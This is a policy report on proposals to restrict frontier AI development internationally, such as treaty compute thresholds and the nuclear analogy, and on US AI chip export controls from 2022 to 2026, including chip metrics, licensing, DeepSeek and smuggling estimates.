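The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

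The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, about 100 times the threshold for the ban. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs around 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in under three weeks but need about five years to reach the upper one. The limit on chips would therefore enforce the ban fairly well but do little to enforce the approval rule.

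The treaty would also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes cheating easier to hide, because a limit on training alone would gradually lose its effect as algorithms improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support compliance. It cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable.

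Inspectors could use some weak points in a secret research programme. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so its researchers would eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors could examine the training code on all monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A secret programme also needs people, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough to interview. Governments could reward informants, as the US securities regulator does; it has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret programme will need only compute, and fewer people will know about it who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

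Scher also considers how to stop existing algorithms and training data from spreading. Companies could publish less and guard more of their work. The US Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent, since it treats information on nuclear weapon design as classified from the start. Scher expects this approach to delay secret projects at first but to give no assurance later, because an important algorithm can be a small piece of knowledge that is hard to protect. A stolen algorithm may also be more useful than the centrifuge drawings A. Q. Khan stole, because a program can run as it is.

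*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such a regime as a way to build a "pause button" for AI, and takes the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as its strongest precedents because both combine legal duties with inspections. Neither treaty is a precedent for a halt that binds the leaders in a technology they still want to develop. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In their view, the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is nonproliferation combined with norms on use. Hatz reports a similar argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from joining them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge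 that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

AI chips have more in common with nuclear material than finished models do.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Weapons material needs large, specialised plants | A few companies make the best chips | Scarce only while the holder keeps them secret |
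| Detectability | Large plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible; small clusters are not | A copied file may leave no trace |
| Civil and military use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | The same chips serve both | The same model can serve both |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs more material | Every chip needs a factory | Close to nothing |
| Speed of change | Old designs still work | New generations arrive every year or two | Better models appear within months |
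| Recall | Inspectors can remove equipment | Officials can seize chips | Nobody can recall published weights |

Even the comparison with chips is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. However, nuclear suppliers never had complete control either. Natural uranium is fairly common, so they mainly restricted specialised equipment, and some of that still reached Khan's customers. Advanced chip factories also rely on specialised equipment, above all machines from the Dutch company ASML.

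China's output suggests that this equipment is hard to replace. Chris McGuire estimates in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, even on generous assumptions. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House when it introduced the chip controls, so he has a stake in their success.

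Hendrycks and colleagues believe that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but Scher considers secret ones the hardest problem. They are probably thinking of data centres of different sizes. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much power as a large town, but a few hundred chips fit into an ordinary building. Even when inspectors know about a site, they can't tell from the outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

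*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear controls benefit from a clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium, but an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than the article suggests, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while no single measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. The closest substitute is a test of a particular skill, and the proposed ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist would need such a test.

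The analogy fails most clearly on copying. A model can be copied in the time it takes to download, whereas a second centrifuge plant takes years to build. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed of spread as the key difference from nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards with a little further training. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still end a customer's access. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, says that Anthropic and OpenAI did so after finding that hackers had used their models in an attack in Mexico.

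Rapid change in AI both helps and hinders control. It brings buyers back to chip suppliers every few years, whereas a stock of weapons-grade uranium lasts for decades. But the number of operations needed to train a model with a given skill keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their upper threshold to become more capable over time, perhaps much more, so negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold.

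### The case for a different framework

The AI Frontiers commentary also objects that the two technologies differ in strategic value. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Export controls may delay competitors, but the commentary argues that trying to lock them out makes little sense. If open models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, few buyers will need the restricted chips. The commentary recommends building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

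The gradual view fits an economy or an army better than a terrorist group, which needs only a model good enough for one attack. Standards bodies would also do little about terrorists, since they don't seek certification. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect nonproliferation to last forever either, and would use the time gained to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how close models are to helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, which the commentary still treated as uncertain in June 2025.

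Klyman and Piliero would focus on how governments use AI. Governments have no monopoly to protect, since companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. But governments can promise not to use AI in certain ways, much as the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through hacking. The United States later accused China of breaking that promise, and a promise between governments doesn't bind groups that never made it. Klyman and Piliero also accept that limits on chips could restrict who builds the most advanced models, but they doubt that anything could contain those models once built.

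*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models run on local hardware, has made it impossible to detect misuse or verify end use in the way that nuclear inspectors do. The paper proposes taxing AI products according to how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and giving credits to developers who help prevent such weapons. A tax could discourage a company from publishing a dangerous model, but it can't affect copies already downloaded. The paper also proposes tariffs and moderate export controls to deal with developers in countries that refuse to take part.

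Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that most authors don't use it to copy nuclear rules directly, and that finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself useful. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one account because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. A chip agreement that fixes one country's lead in place could be rejected for the same reason. These points are a good reason to study nuclear history, but they don't show that any particular proposal would work.

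### Watching buyers and changing what they want

These proposals would monitor buyers and users as well as restrict suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose naming recipients in licences, inspecting end use, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and checking the identity of people who use models. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large computing jobs, because governments need to know who can use large numbers of chips as well as who owns them. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and Scher considers scanning all user prompts and model responses. He warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression.

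Most of this monitoring tracks chips and computing jobs, and the proposals are less specific about how to identify whom a customer is acting for. A registry can show that a chip is in the right building without revealing that its owner is working for someone else. Hendrycks and colleagues list validating know-your-customer (KYC) information among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical fix.

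The proposals do less to address why a buyer wants the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers and do not address terrorists' motives. Belfield's reward gives a country a reason to regulate AI but not to want less of it. Scher and colleagues would offer members security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is closer to the alliance guarantees that kept some countries from seeking nuclear weapons.

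On the podcast, Mallaby proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the United States and China would supply AI to any country that agreed not to publish dangerous models. He argues that Washington had to choose between this bargain and its chip controls, because China won't help police other countries while those controls target it. McGuire replies that the Biden administration considered cooperation but rejected it because it expected China to treat arms control as an American trick to hold it back. He adds that China joined the NPT only in 1992, more than two decades after it took effect.

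McGuire thinks rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union some knowledge of the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost nothing by using them. China would lose more from a ban on powerful open models because, as McGuire notes, Chinese companies currently make the best ones.

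## United States chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the ban several times since. Officials wanted to slow China's military use of AI and keep American developers ahead. By 2026 they were licensing sales of some chips that were more than three times as fast as the slowest chips covered by the original ban, and China was limiting its imports of these faster chips.

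### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced processors. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory.

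American export law covers many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory needs a US licence for certain sales if it makes the goods with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American equipment, so it can't freely sell advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, even if the chips never pass through the United States.

A country that can't import chips will try to make them, so the October 2022 rules also restricted equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories and stopped Americans from helping to run them. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their equipment rules in 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. Chinese factories can still print fine circuits with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. In December 2024 the United States added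 high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

The allies' rules still allow a good deal of trade with China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. Congress was close to passing the Match Act in early December 2026. The act would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls directly on foreign toolmakers. Lawmakers softened one provision so that companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

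### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model, and the formula counts each one as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Most chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes their scores comparable. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

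Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, a shortcut the rule doesn't count. Without the shortcut, the H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second. Nvidia counts multiplying and adding as separate operations, so this number already equals 2 × MacTOPS. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800.

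The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) a second or more. BIS included the second condition because the chips in a large training run must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a slower link, making it legal to sell. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800, which was also legal to sell.

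In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each fell below the TPP limit. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as smaller chips with a high density. Looser controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips, or 1,600 if the density reached 3.2.

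Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and therefore has a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Both numbers are just below the limits.

| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
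| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Needed a licence from April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Restricted |

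The H20 was far slower than the H100 for training but well suited to running a finished model. A language model generates its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, but TPP doesn't count memory. BIS had written a measure that suited training just as developers were starting to use much more computing power to run their models.

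### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies could still smuggle restricted chips through other countries or rent them there. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Eighteen allies and partners were largely exempt. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, would get a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

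A buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's quota. Data-centre operators that met security standards could apply for larger allowances. Officials therefore needed to know who owned a data centre and how secure its chips were, whereas the 2022 ban had depended mainly on the chips' destination. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

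The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce it. Officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* points out that the worldwide licence requirements nevertheless stayed in the regulations.

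The administration formally replaced the rule only in November 2026. A Reuters timeline in Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes a resulting gap in which companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers. Quotas might have slowed the growth of these rentals, though a quota of 50,000 H100s would still have allowed several large data centres.

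### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then told the company within three months that they could resume, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The licences did not come immediately. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* describes thousands of stalled applications at an export bureau that had lost staff and was nearly paralysed. Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the H20 sales.

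By then China was the obstacle to sales. Its government told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips because of security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making the H20. About 700,000 H20s meant for China sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) estimates that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump argued that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, sent a letter asking for an assessment of the chips' military potential before any approvals, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

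The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. They would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X and well below those of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

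The exporter must certify that the exports won't delay American customers' orders and that its shipments of a product to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to check that the chips are no faster than stated in the application.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The Chinese recipient must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS can check these statements, but much of the information comes from the buyer and the exporter, and the laboratory's test of a chip's speed doesn't show who will use it.

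The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them, before sending them to China. The arrangement probably exists because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The route through American territory also made Chinese officials worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

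### Nearly 900,000 approvals and few deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the data on China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000, in decisions made from December 2025 to May 2026.

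The total seems to contradict Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. He had told the same committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

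But the committee counted chips that exporters had permission to send, while Kessler was describing chips that had shipped. The records end on 11 May, and none of the approved chips had shipped by then, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* also reports that the records marked the approved orders "not shipped". Even a complete set of licences would therefore be weak evidence of how much computing power China had gained.

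Deliveries grew after Kessler testified. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that the sum covers all licensed products in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H200 and the H20. Some coverage attributes the whole sum to the H200. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these Hopper products to China, but it gave no reason.

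CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, cites two unnamed people who estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Another source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion. If Nvidia had earned all of that from these chips, each would have cost $4,000, roughly a tenth of the H200's price on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate could be too high. Kessler's testimony included Hong Kong, so if both accounts are right, most of the stock must have arrived after mid-July.

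China's government was responsible for much of the delay. Companies with American approval held off buying in the spring after official guidance, Engadget reports. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, which might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. An earlier proposal would have required companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

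Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered another product that falls below the American limits. According to the same Reuters story, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

According to the licence data, BIS approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to BYD, together 31 per cent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), McGuire, the former Biden official, questions whether there was any serious security review.

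His criticism is strongest for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the Pentagon briefly listed the other three in February 2026 and restored the listing only in June, after the approvals. BIS did reject most of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. But according to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as "low". The committee claims that some of the proposed intermediaries may have been fronts for smuggling.

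Congress may limit the president's freedom to relax the rules again. The AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland expected to pass as part of the annual defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

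### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released V3, which came close to the best American models on many tests. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Many people concluded that American chip controls had failed, partly because V3 seemed to have cost only $5.6 million to train.

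DeepSeek's technical report calculates that number from the chip time used to train V3, which was 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks of continuous use. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. It states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a cluster. It is a reasonable estimate for repeating the final training run, but a new competitor would have to spend much more to reach that point.

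DeepSeek built R1 from V3. It gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, and adjusted the model's weights to favour reasoning that led to correct answers. The company put the cost of this stage at $294,000, using 512 H800s, in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, where it also acknowledged using A100s for early experiments on smaller models. The figure excludes the cost of training V3.

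DeepSeek's total number of chips is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including H100s, H800s and H20s. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. The estimate is compatible with a final training run on 2,048 chips, because a developer needs many more for experiments and for serving customers.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around one American restriction. H800 chips exchange data less than half as fast as H100s, so the engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing communication. They also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which is faster and takes less memory. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text, which further reduces the computation.

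V3 was trained on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 and were legal to sell until October 2023. It therefore shows how much a good team could do with chips that the first version of the rules failed to cover. It is weak evidence about the stricter version, though critics of the controls saw V3's training methods as evidence that a shortage of chips had made Chinese developers more inventive. Anyone with more chips can also use the same methods to train a larger model.

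Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in a January 2025 essay. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost close to the long-running downward trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given this view some support in July 2024, when he told a Chinese interviewer that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

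The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a 2026 study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials had made similar claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. If the study is right, these models owe part of their quality to chips that the United States never allowed into China, and not only to their developers' ingenuity with limited hardware. Researchers can't tell from the patterns whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

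### A lead in computing power

The clearest evidence that controls have worked is China's shortage of chips. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only part of the world's clusters, and a cluster's location doesn't always show who uses it, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls can't account for the whole difference.

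Chinese factories have not made enough AI chips to replace those restricted by the controls. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times as many foreign chips in under six months. McGuire estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, argued that Huawei's apparent progress relied on a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* (2025) reports that he predicted Huawei's next chip would be worse because it depended on Chinese factories. On his account, the administration had credited Chinese industry with gains that came from a failure to enforce the controls.

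Chinese buyers pay high prices for servers with Nvidia chips, which also suggests that Huawei cannot supply enough chips of similar quality. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market by the end of October 2026, according to Reuters's source. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

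Developers have complained of shortages too. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources. When the United States restricted rented chips that November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The prices make these complaints fairly credible, though companies may exaggerate shortages to excuse a weaker model or argue against the rules.

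The size of the lead in models that this shortage has produced is less clear. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in six months if American developers stopped, which suggests a fairly short lead. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States but warned that more American chips could strengthen China's military and AI industry, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A six-month lead may be valuable if the better model quickly finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers, but it is worth less to a government that needs years to turn a new model into a working military system.

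### The cost of the controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years and that the rules had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia later told investors to expect almost no revenue from Chinese data centres. Developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching to another supplier expensive. If Chinese companies adapt their software to Huawei's chips anyway, the United States loses a way to put pressure on them, and Huawei gains customers who can help it improve its chips.

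Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C had become good enough for many uses. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how officials allowed H200 exports to China, hoping that selling a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best would slow that effort while preserving the American lead.

The objection is that China wanted its own chips long before the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as domestic ones become more capable. It also reports that former officials were concerned that Washington was trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do.

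China's response to the H200 is a rough test of the case for selling chips to China. The Chinese government limited imports even though companies wanted the chips, and told those companies to run models on Chinese processors. American sales therefore did little to weaken the government's commitment to domestic production. Supporters of sales could reply that China had already learned from the ban not to depend on American suppliers, and that an offer in 2022 might have worked better. Nobody can test that now, but China's earlier policies make it doubtful.

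The effect of future sales depends largely on how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. While the factories are short of good equipment, they can probably sell every advanced chip they make, so imports would mostly add to China's computing power. If they learn to mass-produce advanced chips, imports would start to take customers from Huawei. This would strengthen Trump's argument for selling, but China would by then have less need to buy.

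## Smuggled chips and checks after the sale

Chinese buyers have also obtained many chips that the US never licensed for sale to them. Chinese law allows dealers to sell these chips, so some advertise openly. Smuggling often starts with a lawful export to a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a place such as Malaysia usually imports the chips, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. A seller or official who checks only the first buyer's paperwork will therefore probably miss the diversion.

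### How many chips reached China

Totals for smuggled chips are estimates, because nobody has counted them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so each of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about two and a half. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

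Epoch AI used two methods. It first listed the cases that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The increase affects the estimate most. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China, and investigators and journalists notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they notice a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they notice 80 per cent, it is less than 190,000.

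Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note puts the upper limit at 60. Epoch AI argues that smugglers are easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems right, but it is still a guess that chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders. Two of the listed cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, and neither had led to a conviction when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

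The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives a very wide range. Epoch AI then raised the result somewhat to include companies that arrange their own smuggling. This method produced a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first, and Epoch AI combined the two with more weight on the first. The rough agreement between them is some reassurance, although both methods drew on a few of the same press investigations.

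Smuggling on this scale seems to be fairly recent. According to Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged in late 2023 that the volume was relatively low but would probably grow. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The timing makes sense because the United States had just banned the modified chips that Nvidia had been selling legally to China.

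CNAS's later estimate was much higher, with a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Some sellers stated how many they had, and CNAS (2025) used those numbers to estimate a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and several may be offering the same ones.

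C4ADS, the non-profit that used shipping records to study Pakistan's nuclear purchases, has documented far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Those 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 450 chips.

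| Source | Period | Amount smuggled | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Press reports and online listings |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips (211,000 to 1.1 million) | Alleged cases and the Chinese black market |
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | Around 500 chips, at $30,000 each | Trade and procurement records that name the chips |

C4ADS's total is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's because C4ADS counted only chips named in the available records. This method misses any shipment that a smuggler describes as ordinary computer parts, and C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Its records are more useful for identifying buyers. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, the users the controls were meant to keep out.

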